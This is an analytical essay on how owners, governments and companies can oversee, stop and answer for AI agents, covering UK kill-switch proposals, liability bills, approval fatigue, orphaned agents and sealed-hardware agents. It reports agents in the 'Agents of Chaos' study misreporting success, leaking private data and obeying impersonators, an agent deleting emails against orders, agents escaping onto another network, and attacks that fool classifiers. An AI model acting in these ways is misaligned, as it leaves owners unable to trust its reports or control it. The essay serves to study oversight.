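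Much of the clause dealt with preparation, which could have shortened the contact stage. Data centre operators would have had to install the equipment needed to obey a shutdown order, keep secure channels open to the government and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would have had to report the incident and act to prevent another before restarting. Failing to meet these requirements would have been an offence, and officials who suspected one could have closed premises or switched systems off themselves. An operator could then have asked the High Court to cancel the requirements or order compensation. The Secretary of State would have had to explain any shutdown order to Parliament within seven days.

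The Commons discussed the clause on 16 June but never voted on it. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists three amendments that went to a vote that day before the bill passed its third reading, and none of them was Sobel's.

Lord Clement-Jones, Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding then put a revised version to the House of Lords. The power covers AI systems "deployed on a substantial scale", and the duties to prepare apply to the companies that deploy them as well as to data centres (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 26 August 2026). The maximum penalty is two years in prison. This version is better suited to commercial models because the government could order a company to switch off one system and leave the rest of a data centre running. Clement-Jones called the power a "vital safety net" (Kelly,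 *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, 2026).

The UK government rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for dangerous AI in September. It argued that blocking dangerous models inside Britain would achieve little if people could still use or develop them elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, sympathised with the decision. He considers a single country's switch mostly ineffective unless it involves AI providers and the whole infrastructure, according to Monitor's Slovenian report *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026).

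That objection is strong for a model that anyone can download, since copies abroad would keep running. It is weaker for an attack running on machines in Britain, because shutting them down would at least end that part of the attack. A British data centre order would not reach machines abroad.

The government preferred other powers. Its own amendments in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) would let ministers order organisations in essential sectors to disable or stop using a supplier's products on national security grounds, even if the supplier is abroad. Such an order could cut a foreign agent off from a British power company without stopping the agent. It would also have to allow a reasonable time for any action it required, so it may be too slow for an attack already under way.

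Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that an amendment of 19 October was meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) describes a government clause from the same month that would allow ministers to inspect AI companies anywhere, test their systems and penalise those that refused, and complains that Parliament would have very little time to examine it. Inspection would help the government see a danger sooner, but officials would still need another way to stop an agent that was already causing harm.

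### Who can stop an agent and who answers for it

Having a lever to stop an agent doesn't make a company responsible for what the agent does. The server company could have ended the joinery's runaway script, but it didn't write the script or choose to use the agent. The joinery is responsible for the script, even though its bookkeeper was asleep. A lever map should therefore have a separate column for who must pay, explain or put things right, though this column will often be less certain than the others. Tang and Saadé find that the law on principals and agents, product liability and contracts gives only partial guidance when an AI agent causes harm.

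Contracts can move the cost again. A developer's terms may require the customer to indemnify it, or cover the developer's losses if somebody sues. The customer may have its own agreement with another company, and chains of subcontracted agents complicate this further. An eleven-person joinery could end up paying for a fault in a model it had no way to test.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, tried to reverse this for the worst disasters by publishing the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for US state legislatures to adopt. The bill includes a finding that frontier developers routinely use contracts to pass liability to companies with limited ability to test or safeguard the models, but the institute cites no evidence for it.

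The bill would impose strict liability, so a victim would not have to prove that a developer was careless. It would apply to developers that have used more than about 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in a training run and have a model capable of catastrophic harm. Catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths, serious injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A developer could not argue in its defense that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

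If several such developers had contributed to the model, a victim could recover the full amount from any of them, and that developer could then seek shares from the others. Independent operators, hosts and users would not be liable under the bill, although other laws would still apply to them. The bill would also void contracts requiring any of them to indemnify a frontier developer for this liability.

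Developers that publish weights could object that they would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of those weights, or of a model derived from them, for five years after release, even though they couldn't recall the copies. The institute could answer that these developers did control whether to publish, and that liability gives them a reason to decide carefully.

Exempting operators from strict liability is harder to defend, because they have the most precise controls over an agent and may be the first to notice a problem. They could still be sued for negligence, but a victim would have to prove fault and might sue the developer instead. Operators would then have less reason to pay for close supervision. But holding them strictly liable too would bring back the problem the institute wants to solve, since few operators could pay for a catastrophe or insure against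 one.

The bill's drafting causes other problems. Whether a model counts as "frontier" depends partly on whether it could cause a catastrophe, which a developer may not know until one happens. The rule on published weights and several exemptions use the term "high-capability AI model", which the bill never fully defines. A state's law would also apply whenever people could access the model from within that state, even if the harm occurred elsewhere, so a single state could set the rule for much of the world. Companies would almost certainly challenge that in court.

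The bill would also not change who bears ordinary losses. A pallet of unwanted hinges would not count as a catastrophe, and the ban on indemnities covers only liability under the bill, so the joinery would still be bound by whatever it had agreed with the developer.

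## Owned agents working without supervision

The joinery's agent wrote its runaway script at six on a Saturday morning, while everyone at the firm was asleep. The bookkeeper had set the agent to run on a timer months earlier, and it had caused no trouble before that morning. Owners often stop supervising this way, without abandoning the agent, through small decisions that each make sense at the time. They may still think of themselves as supervisors.

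### How owners stop checking

People who keep getting permission requests tend to stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and says users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can avoid it by running the agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where it can do little damage, or by turning off every permission prompt. The sandbox is safer, but users have to configure it for each new thing the agent needs to do.

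Blanket permissions are a less obvious way to avoid supervising an agent. A developer who is tired of approving Python scripts can tell Claude Code to allow any command that runs Python. Because a Python script can delete files, send data or start other programs, that rule allows almost anything. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule for shell commands by June 2026. By the company's count, 5% allowed every command and another 43% had rules that amounted to much the same. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

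Agents also keep working after their owners go home. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, runs research agents overnight, and its engineers review the finished code changes in the morning. A single instruction can now produce a lot of work to review. OpenAI estimates that by May 2026, 25.6% of sampled individual users of its coding agent, Codex, had made at least one request for work that would take a person more than eight hours.

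### More actions than anyone can read

Even a conscientious reviewer runs out of time. Suppose a firm has 20 agents that each take 60 actions an hour, and one person who needs 15 seconds to review an action:

- The agents take 20 × 60 = 1,200 actions an hour.
- The reviewer can read 3,600 ÷ 15 = 240 actions an hour.
- She therefore sees 240 ÷ 1,200 = 20% of them.

Reviewing every action would take five reviewers working without a break. If the agents run around the clock and the reviewer works eight hours a day, she reads 1,920 of their 28,800 daily actions, or less than 7%. The firm could make the agents wait for her approval, but each would then manage only 12 actions an hour. Few firms would accept losing four-fifths of the work, so the firm would probably drop the approval step.

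A reviewer can also miss a bad action that she reads. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a specially built environment, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At 15 seconds each, the firm's reviewer gets through 50 prompts in under 13 minutes. If she then did no better than the testers, she would catch about 5% of the bad actions in the fifth that she reads, or about 1% of all bad actions.

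Real owners may catch more dangerous commands than the testers did, since the testers had no project of their own to lose. Anthropic also had a reason to publicise the result, because it was promoting auto mode as an automated replacement. In auto mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It missed only six that a tester had caught, but 110 got past both the classifier and the testers.

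Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker, because users had chosen their own mode and the sample contained only flagged sessions. Auto mode became the default for most individual subscribers in August 2026. An agent in auto mode works without human supervision, but software checks its actions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

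### What users do in practice

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that new users fully automated approval in 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9% of turns. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. The Decoder is more skeptical, observing that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

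The data fit both readings. Interruptions nearly doubled, but 91% of turns still ran without one, and an uninterrupted turn doesn't show whether the user was watching. Not every interruption was a rescue. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% of interruptions Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

People seem to read some requests, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans come up less often and give users something to disagree with.

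Anthropic's figures for other companies' agents look more reassuring, though they rest on Claude's judgements of single tool calls. Of nearly a million calls through Anthropic's public API, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, though that involvement could be very slight, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, where a reviewer would probably be most useful.

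### What the makers of agents disclose

An owner who wants to supervise an agent depends on the controls its maker provides. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, uses public material available at the end of 2025 to document 30 prominent agents. The index, hosted at MIT, covers chat assistants, browser agents and business tools.

| What the public material shows | Agents, out of 30 |
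|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No way to stop it, although it runs by itself | 4 |
| A "watch mode" for following critical actions live | 5 |
| Detailed records of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice at the usage limit | 12 |

Controls vary by type of product. Command-line agents tend to ask before editing files or running commands, while browser agents ask only before steps such as payments and logins, if they ask at all. Two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no easy way to step in once a task had begun. Some business platforms could not stop one of a customer's agents without stopping them all. HubSpot's agents required approval by default, but those triggered by a change in the data could run in the background without approval.

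Staufer and colleagues read documentation and tried some demos, but they didn't test how the agents behaved, so they can't rule out that an agent has an undocumented stop button or that a documented one doesn't work. They found no public information for 135 of 240 entries on safety, and only four developers replied with substantive comments when asked to check the results. A buyer would often have to test an agent to learn whether it can be supervised at all.

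### Agents of Chaos

The laboratory study *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what can happen to an owned agent while its owner is away. In February 2026, the team set up six OpenClaw agents and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them over two weeks. Four of the agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) ran on Kimi K2.5, and the other two (Doug and Mira) ran on Claude Opus 4.6.

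Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, memory files and access to a Discord chat server. It could run any shell command and rewrite its own instructions. The main owners were two researchers, Chris and Andy, but the other participants could message the agents directly.

The agents carried out many requests from people who didn't own them. Doug and Mira ran commands and moved files for a researcher who gave no reason. Another researcher told Ash that he was short of time, and Ash sent him a list of 124 emails, followed by the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Jarvis refused to reveal a Social Security number that was in an email, then forwarded the whole email, including the number.

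Ash also wiped its own email setup after a non-owner asked it to delete a secret. It reported that the secret was gone, but Chris could still see the message in his online mailbox. An owner who relied on the agent's report would have been wrong about both the secret and the state of the email system.

A researcher tried to impersonate Ash's owner, Chris, by changing his own Discord display name to "Chris". In a channel where Ash had already dealt with the researcher, it checked the underlying user ID and refused. The impersonation succeeded in a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation. Ash deleted its memory and configuration files, changed its name and gave the researcher administrative access. Putting Chris's permanent user ID in Ash's instructions would have made this harder on Discord, but not on services without such an ID.

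The researchers also made four attempts to trap agents in loops:

- Asked to watch its files until they stopped changing, Ash waited about three minutes and finished.
- Asked to update a file and also monitor it, Ash started two background scripts with no end condition and reported success.
- Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second Flux and published its source code to compare, but sorted out the confusion in about six minutes.
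- Told to keep answering each other, Ash and Flux talked for about an hour before ending the arrangement themselves.

In the first version of the paper, Shapira and colleagues reported that this last conversation lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (the chunks of text that models process). They withdrew the nine-day figure in the revised version, which gives the one-hour figure instead. The background scripts are more worrying for an absent owner, because they would have kept running after everyone had forgotten the request.

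Several attacks failed. An agent refused more than 14 variations on fake system commands and authority tags. Ash wouldn't forge an email's sender, and Jarvis wouldn't alter stored emails directly even though it had access. Doug warned Mira that a researcher's requests looked like manipulation, and Mira said it would stop complying. However, Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of the new policy in Mira's memory. Doug and Mira also rejected a stranger who said that he was the real Andy and that an impostor had taken over Andy's accounts. Their check was poor because they asked the supposedly stolen Discord account whether it was genuine.

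Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist, which requires only one clear example. They didn't estimate how often they happen. Several researchers tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, and the paper doesn't record every failed attempt, so the success rate is unknown.

The safe cases have the same limitation. Even if the 14 refusals had been independent trials, they would be compatible with a true failure rate as high as 19%. The study also provides no basis for ranking the two models, because their agents faced different people and different tricks. Its setup went against OpenClaw's security advice not to let untrusted people message an agent directly. A careful owner would therefore face fewer of these attacks, but the study is still useful as a list of things to test.

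### An owner who was watching

Chris could sometimes correct problems as soon as he checked. After a researcher had pressed Ash for over an hour to leave the server, one message from Chris made it stay. Summer Yue, a Meta safety researcher, was watching her agent from the start but couldn't stop it by message and had to run to her computer.

Yue had asked OpenClaw to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session exceeds the limit, OpenClaw compresses the older part into a summary, a step called compaction. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she says the summary left out her instruction.

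She made that diagnosis herself and wasn't certain of it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had already removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find, but thought she might have missed one. Accounts of the damage differ. Windows Central reports hundreds of deleted emails and Goldman an entire inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails.

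Commenters told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop", according to Tom's Hardware. If so, she may have been able to stop the agent from her phone but failed because she phrased her orders differently. Afterwards the agent wrote a rule into its memory file requiring explicit approval. The rule should survive compaction, but it is only text, so the agent could still fail to follow it. Yue's post drew nearly 10 million views, according to Fortune (2026), but that doesn't show the case is typical.

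### Is this just delegation?

A manager can control her staff's work without reading every email they send. Anthropic similarly argues that effective oversight of agents means being in a position to intervene when it matters, which doesn't require approving every action. Under Chin and colleagues' definition, too, the joinery can control its buying without anyone watching the orders go out. An owner who watches everything an agent does also loses most of the benefit of having one.

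The reply is that delegation works only while the owner can notice a mistake and reverse it in time:

*time to notice + time to stop + time to undo < time until the harm becomes permanent*

If the joinery's agent orders the wrong screws on Monday, the bookkeeper finds out on Friday, and the supplier accepts returns for 14 days, the firm loses a little time and perhaps the postage. But once Jarvis had forwarded the email with the Social Security number, no review could have reversed the harm.

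Speed and scale make the condition harder to meet. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions on its API were irreversible. At that rate, the 20 agents would take about ten irreversible actions an hour, or 115 in a twelve-hour night. Small error rates also add up. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system that gets 95% of steps right "becomes chaotic" over 20 steps. If errors are independent, only 36% of 20-step runs would be error-free.

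The comparison with staff also assumes that an agent can tell who its boss is. Ash could tell its boss, Chris, from an impostor in one chat channel but not in the next. People fall for impostors too, but an employee who had worked with Chris for weeks probably wouldn't give access to a stranger just for using his name.

The reply seems right, but it is an objection to particular actions, not to all unsupervised running. Nuro's overnight agents can meet the condition if their code changes take effect only after an engineer approves them. The same agent can also be safe to leave unsupervised for one job but dangerous for another. Bret Greenstein, a consultant whom Goldman interviewed, would let an agent scan messages or follow the news while he slept, but wasn't sure he would let it answer customer feedback.

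### Signs that supervision is only nominal

Supervision has become nominal when the supervisor could no longer change the outcome. An owner can look for several signs:

- The agent takes more actions than its reviewer could read at her actual pace.
- She approves a payment as quickly as a request to list some files.
- The settings contain blanket permissions that nobody remembers adding.
- Customers or suppliers find the agent's mistakes before she does.
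- She has never practised stopping the agent, or doesn't know which command works.

A high approval rate is weaker evidence of careless review than it looks. Users who approve 97% of requests may be clicking without reading, or 97% of the requests may be fine. OpenAI found that an automated reviewer, which doesn't get bored, approved 99.1% of the requests its Codex agents made to go beyond their sandbox. A better test of whether a reviewer is paying attention is to show her a harmless prompt that looks dangerous and see whether she refuses it, as Anthropic did in an experiment.

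### Remedies

*Narrow permissions*, like the limit on the joinery's card, work even when nobody is watching the agent. An agent without email access, for example, can't send a mistaken email overnight. Narrow permissions also reduce the number of requests a person has to read. OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends that users who face too many routine requests first correct the sandbox's boundary, rather than teach the reviewer to approve them. The drawbacks are the set-up work and the mistakes an agent can still make within its limits.

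*Reversible actions* give the owner more time to catch mistakes. An agent can move emails to a bin that empties after 30 days, save replies as drafts, or queue orders so that the bookkeeper can cancel them. If Yue's agent had only been able to archive emails, she would not have had to run to her computer. But someone still has to check the bin before it empties, and the owner can't take back information that has already reached a stranger.

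*Sampling by risk* makes better use of limited attention. OpenAI follows this principle with Codex, letting low-risk actions run inside a sandbox and stopping riskier ones for review. Suppose 60 of the 1,200 actions the 20 agents take each hour are payments, deletions or messages to customers. The reviewer can spend 45 seconds on each of these and use the other 15 minutes to check 60 of the remaining actions at random. She reads 120 actions instead of the 240 in a random 20% sample, but she sees all 60 risky ones instead of about 12.

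This depends on sorting the actions correctly. Planted instructions can make a harmful action look routine, and Willison worries about them more than about accidents. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its newest models in auto mode, which Willison calls "big claims". Apollo Research, a safety company, tested auto mode with a wider range of synthetic attacks, and the classifier still missed 7% of them after improvements. The 60 random checks give the reviewer a chance to find risky actions that the sorting missed.

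## Agents with an owner on paper and nobody watching

Random checks and reversible actions only help if someone reviews what the agent did. Suppose everyone at the joinery forgets the purchasing agent after the bookkeeper leaves in March. She had paid £240 in advance for the model, enough for another 480 days at 50p a day. If the firm's card is set to top up the account automatically, the money may never run out.

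### How agents lose the people who watch them

When an employee leaves, the employer usually closes her accounts. Obsidian Security, which sells security software, describes how this process can miss the separate credentials of an agent she built. Nobody then receives the agent's alerts.

The blog post *Orphaned agents* lists other causes that don't involve anyone leaving the company. The owner changes teams, managers cancel the project or reorganise the department, or everyone forgets about the agent. If the company fails, whoever winds it up may have the right to stop its agents but not know they exist. An agent can also leave work running after a conversation ends, as Ash did in *Agents of Chaos* with two endless background scripts.

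A name in a company's register is weak evidence that anyone would act. For example, the listed owner may be a bookkeeper who has left and no longer has access, while her successor has the password but assumes the agent belongs to the foreman. The test in *Orphaned agents* is whether someone other than the agent's author can stop it within an hour, at 2am, without breaking anything else. A firm could try this by phoning the registered owner unannounced and asking her to pause the agent for ten minutes. If she manages it, she is reachable and able to act, even if she rarely checks the agent. If she doesn't know which agent the caller means, the register no longer names someone the firm can rely on to stop it.

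### Forgotten accounts and credentials

There is no reliable count of unwatched agents inside organisations. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry non-profit, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals, and 82% said their organisation had found a previously unknown agent in the past year. Only 21% reported a formal process for retiring agents. Token Security, which sells tools for finding and managing agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

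The 82% also doesn't measure neglect. An employee may build an agent without telling the IT department and still check its work every day, and an agent can stay in the inventory for years after its owner stops checking it.

Official investigations of older software, not AI agents, give firmer evidence of the harm forgotten access can cause. CISA's *Threat Actor Leverages Compromised Account of Former Employee*, a 2024 advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, describes how an intruder broke into a state government organisation using a former employee's administrator account, which the organisation had not promptly disabled. The intruder then probably found a second administrator's password on a server that the former employee had managed. The organisation learned of the break-in only after internal documents appeared on a dark web site.

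A break-in at Microsoft began with an old test account that lacked a second login check, according to Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024). The attackers also took over an old test application that still had elevated access to the company's corporate systems, and used it to get into mailboxes (iTnews' *Russian threat group crafted malicious OAuth apps to breach Microsoft*). The application is the closest parallel to a forgotten agent because it was software with its own permissions.

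At Coupang, a South Korean online retailer, a signing key still worked after the engineer who held it left in November 2024. According to the science ministry, the engineer used the stolen key to create fake login tokens (teiss' *South Korea blames Coupang data breach on management failure, not sophisticated attack*). The break-in started in April 2025, and officials blamed management failure (Reuters' *South Korea blames Coupang data breach on management failure, not sophisticated attack* (2026)). Investigators put the leak at about 33.67 million items of personal data, Asia Business Daily reports.

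A thief who takes over an unwatched agent's credentials may be harder to spot than one who takes over a dormant account. A login to an account unused for a year looks odd, but a thief's login can pass for routine activity if the account belongs to a purchasing agent that logs in every morning.

### Registered agents that may not exist

Public registers can have the opposite fault and list agents that nobody ever ran. ERC-8004, a standard launched in January 2026, lets anyone register an agent's identity on Ethereum and similar blockchains. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 173,473 registrations on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. An entry is supposed to link to a file describing the agent and how to reach it.

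| Blockchain | Registrations | No link to a file | Valid file that declares a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 53% | 3% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 9% | 4% |
| Base | 50,985 | 37% | 15% |

The last column adds up to roughly 12,000 entries, or 7% of the total. The paper's abstract calls these services "live", but the detailed classification checks only that the file declares a service, so the number of working agents could be lower. In a separate count, the forum post *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that about 95% of some 34,000 registered agents had no clients.

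Anyone can register an agent, so the totals are easy to inflate. An updated version of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) identifies many wallets that register a single agent each, perhaps to collect free tokens, and a few that register dozens each. The first holder of an entry may also not be the one who runs the agent. Xiong and colleagues found that an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 entries on Base and passed 6,909 of them to other addresses.

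Many of these 160,000 entries probably never had a working agent behind them, so the count is not a reliable estimate of how many running agents are no longer monitored.

### Worms that outlived their makers' interest

Malicious software can keep running long after its makers have gone. Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Defenders redirected the infected machines to their own server, a technique called sinkholing, so the attackers could no longer control them. The attackers abandoned the worm, but *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that nearly a million machines were still infected six years later. Arrests didn't clean the machines either, though the encyclopedia article *Conficker worm* mentions four arrests and one prison sentence.

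In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by 37% a year. At that rate, half are still infected after about 18 months and 6% after six years. Asghari and colleagues found no evidence that national clean-up campaigns had helped, and suggest that people may have removed some infections by replacing their computers. Some internet providers may have considered the neutralised worm too small a threat to act on. Yet The Register (2015) reported that about 284,000 of the machines also carried GameOver Zeus, another malicious program.

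One version of the spying program PlugX spread through USB sticks and kept contacting a control server after its operators had lost control of it. The security firm Sekoia bought the server's IP address for $7 (The Record's *PlugX malware infections more than 170 countries*). *Unplugging PlugX* (Aime and Meslay, 2024) reports that 2.5 million IP addresses contacted the server over six months, with 90,000 to 100,000 doing so on a typical day. Whoever controlled the server could have sent new commands to the infected machines (SecurityWeek's *Self spreading PlugX USB drive malware plagues over 90k IP addresses*).

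French authorities ran an operation to clean up PlugX and shared the method with other countries through Europol, according to Security Affairs' *PlugX malware disinfection operation*. The FBI removed PlugX from thousands of computers (Schneier on Security's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025)). A commenter on that post explains that the program removed itself when its control server sent the command. Conficker's clean-up had depended much more on the owners of individual machines, many of whom presumably didn't know their machines were infected.

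Worms spread by themselves and use their victims' computers and electricity, whereas an ordinary AI agent stops when somebody stops paying for its model or server. A forgotten agent that runs open weights on an office computer is closer to Conficker, because there may be no separate bill for anyone to question.

### Finding unwatched agents

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from six cyber agencies in five countries, advises organisations to keep a trusted register of agents, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any agent or key that isn't in it. These checks catch unlisted agents but would miss a listed agent whose owner is gone, so organisations also have to check that each agent's owner is still there.

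| Step | Where to look | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| List every agent | Timers, servers, API keys, app permissions and model bills | A register that only its authors update |
| Date the last human contact | The last time a person read its work, corrected it or changed its task | Recent activity by the agent itself |
| Find who pays | Card statements, prepaid balances and automatic top-ups | A finance clerk who pays the bill without knowing what it is for |
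| Find who receives alerts | Send a harmless test alert and wait for a reply | A shared mailbox that nobody opens |

The joinery's agent was active this morning, but nobody has read its orders since March. The accountant pays the server bill, and the test alert goes to the former bookkeeper's mailbox. Together, these facts are enough to call the agent unwatched.

The firm should then suspend the agent and wait, perhaps for a full month, to see whether anyone misses it. If nobody does, the firm can retire it for good. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, a standard for Australian government bodies, requires them to shut down the agent's processes and deal with its memory, tools, logs and other resources. Deleting only the program could leave a working password on a server, like the one the intruder in CISA's case probably found. The firm should save any logs it might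 need before clearing the rest.

### Making authority expire

A search for unwatched agents misses any that become unwatched afterward. Expiring credentials work between searches because, as *Orphaned agents* argues, they don't depend on anyone detecting that an owner has left or lost interest. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend credentials that expire when the job is done, and time limits on any authority an agent passes on.

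For a continuing job like the joinery's buying, a person has to renew the agent's credential. Suppose each renewal takes the bookkeeper five minutes, including a look at recent orders, and costs the firm £2. Suppose also that once every five years, on average, the person watching the agent stops at a random moment, and the agent then spends £60 a day on stock nobody needs until its credential expires.

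| | 24-hour credential | 7-day credential | One-year credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest unwatched running time | 24 hours | 168 hours | 8,760 hours |
| Average unwatched running time | 12 hours | 3.5 days | 182.5 days |
| Cost of renewals per year | £730 | £104 | £2 |
| Expected waste per year | £6 | £42 | £2,190 |
| Total per year | £736 | £146 | £2,192 |

The 24-hour credential cuts the longest unwatched run by a factor of 365, but it costs about 30 hours of work a year and somebody has to renew it on Sundays. For the joinery, a weekly credential is much cheaper overall. If *c* is the cost of a renewal, *p* the expected number of times a year that the agent loses its watcher, *L* the daily loss and *T* the credential's life in days, then:

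*yearly cost = 365c/T + pLT/2*

The cost is lowest when *T* = √(730*c*/*pL*), which is about 11 days here. If the agent could lose £10,000 a day, the best interval would be just under a day. The formula assumes that harm builds up steadily, so it would be a poor guide for an agent that can do something irreversible within a minute.

Daily renewal is also tedious, and the bookkeeper may write a script that does it at 5:55 every morning. The credential then never expires, so the agent can run unwatched indefinitely. This is worse than the one-year credential, which would at least run out. The log would also contain 365 apparent approvals a year. Requiring her to touch a physical security key would block a simple script, though she could still touch it without reading anything. The agent should not be able to renew its own authority.

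Anything that can issue credentials must also expire. Coupang's former engineer could make new login tokens because the signing key still worked, so short-lived tokens would have been little protection. Some agents do work that shouldn't stop suddenly, such as monitoring the temperature of a vaccine fridge. For those, a warning should reach a second person well before the deadline, and the fridge needs an ordinary alarm that doesn't depend on the agent.

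### Whether a forgetful owner is still in control

The joinery could still stop its forgotten agent in minutes by shutting down the server, so in that sense it has kept its power over the agent. It also still has to answer for the agent's orders. But nobody there knows the agent is still running. Chin and colleagues count a capacity only if the system will actually use it, so by their definition the firm has lost control of its buying.

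Like the joinery, a sleeping owner doesn't know what her agent is doing, but she will check on it in the morning. The joinery has no reason to check until a supplier phones or a pallet of hinges arrives. It might then regain control within the hour if someone can find the server password. Otherwise, it would have to persuade the server company that the account is its own.

The supplier's call may also come too late, because someone else may already have learned how to direct an agent that its owner has long forgotten. Sekoia bought PlugX's abandoned control address for $7, and somebody with worse intentions could have bought it first.

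## Agents without an owner

Suppliers know to bill the joinery for its purchasing agent's orders, even if the joinery badly neglects the agent. The tide-table agent described earlier has nobody that suppliers would know to bill. Its anonymous makers have drifted apart, and readers' payments keep its server running. But many agents that look ownerless still have somebody who is entitled to direct them or is accountable for them.

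### Four ways to lose an owner

Hu and Fangting expect an agent to drift after its owner dies or loses the keys, because new models replace the old one and the agent's memory grows while nobody corrects it. Legally, though, a death rarely leaves property without an owner, since it passes to the heirs, or to the state if there are none. If a daughter inherits an agent she has never heard of, nobody is watching it. If she learns about it but can't find the password, she has the right to direct it but no way to do so.

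An owner can also renounce an agent. The AI policy writer Dean Ball reports in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that he has met people, some of them well funded, who intend to release swarms of self-funding agents. Some see this as performance art, and others are convinced that software can't be dangerous. An owner who renounces an agent gives up control but may still be responsible for what it does. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) argues that deployed agents have publicly exceeded their instructions before, so this kind of harm is foreseeable, and a deployer can't use the defense that nobody predicted the particular act. Someone who renounced an agent on purpose would have an even weaker excuse, but a victim would have to find them to hold them responsible.

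Some developers build an agent so that nobody, including themselves, holds its keys. Nobody can then take over its accounts, but somebody still operates the machine it runs on.

Finally, an agent could leave its owner's systems by copying itself to machines elsewhere. The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face's network in July 2026 didn't do that. Ball points out that their weights stayed on OpenAI's own computers, where somebody could have shut them down. If they had left, OpenAI would have lost that control but might still have been responsible for them. According to Blycha and colleagues, California sued the OpenAI Foundation in November over alleged cyberattacks, including this one, accusing OpenAI of testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

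### The sealed-hardware experiments

In 2024 the AI company Nous Research and the blockchain research group Flashbots tried to build an agent that nobody could secretly control. People were already following Truth Terminal, a chatbot by the artist Andy Ayrey with its own social media account and a fortune in cryptocurrency. According to Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free*, a person had to copy out the chatbot's replies and post them. Ayrey also held the passwords, so followers couldn't tell whose words they were reading. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) instead describes the chatbot as managing both the account and the money by itself.

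The new agent, TEE_HEE, posted to X every half hour and controlled an Ethereum wallet. Its passwords and keys sat in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's administrator can't look into. But several parties kept some power over it:

| Who | What they could still do |
|---|---|
| The team | Switch off the single machine it ran on |
| The administrator | Take back the account after seven days, when the program released the passwords |
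| OpenRouter, the service that passed its requests to a model | Stop answering, or return different answers |
| X | Suspend the account |

TEE_HEE had owners, who had arranged for nobody, including themselves, to be able to steer it for seven days. They could still stop it at any moment, and they had publicly identified themselves as its makers. Nous Research called it "fully autonomous", while *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) makes the more modest claim that no developer could act as the agent during the run.

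Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong of the Phala Network started in 2024, ran agents that held their own wallets and issued tokens, a kind of tradable digital coin. An agent whose tokens became valuable enough could produce two child agents. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) cites Spore.fun as a live case of agents operating with "no human able to reach in and stop them". However, people who held a parent's tokens influenced its children by voting on their characteristics and purpose, according to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025). In Bobu's Magic Show, a related experiment that Flashbots' forum describes in *TEE-enabled Social Games*, users kept ownership of their accounts, and the holder of one developer account could have ended the show.

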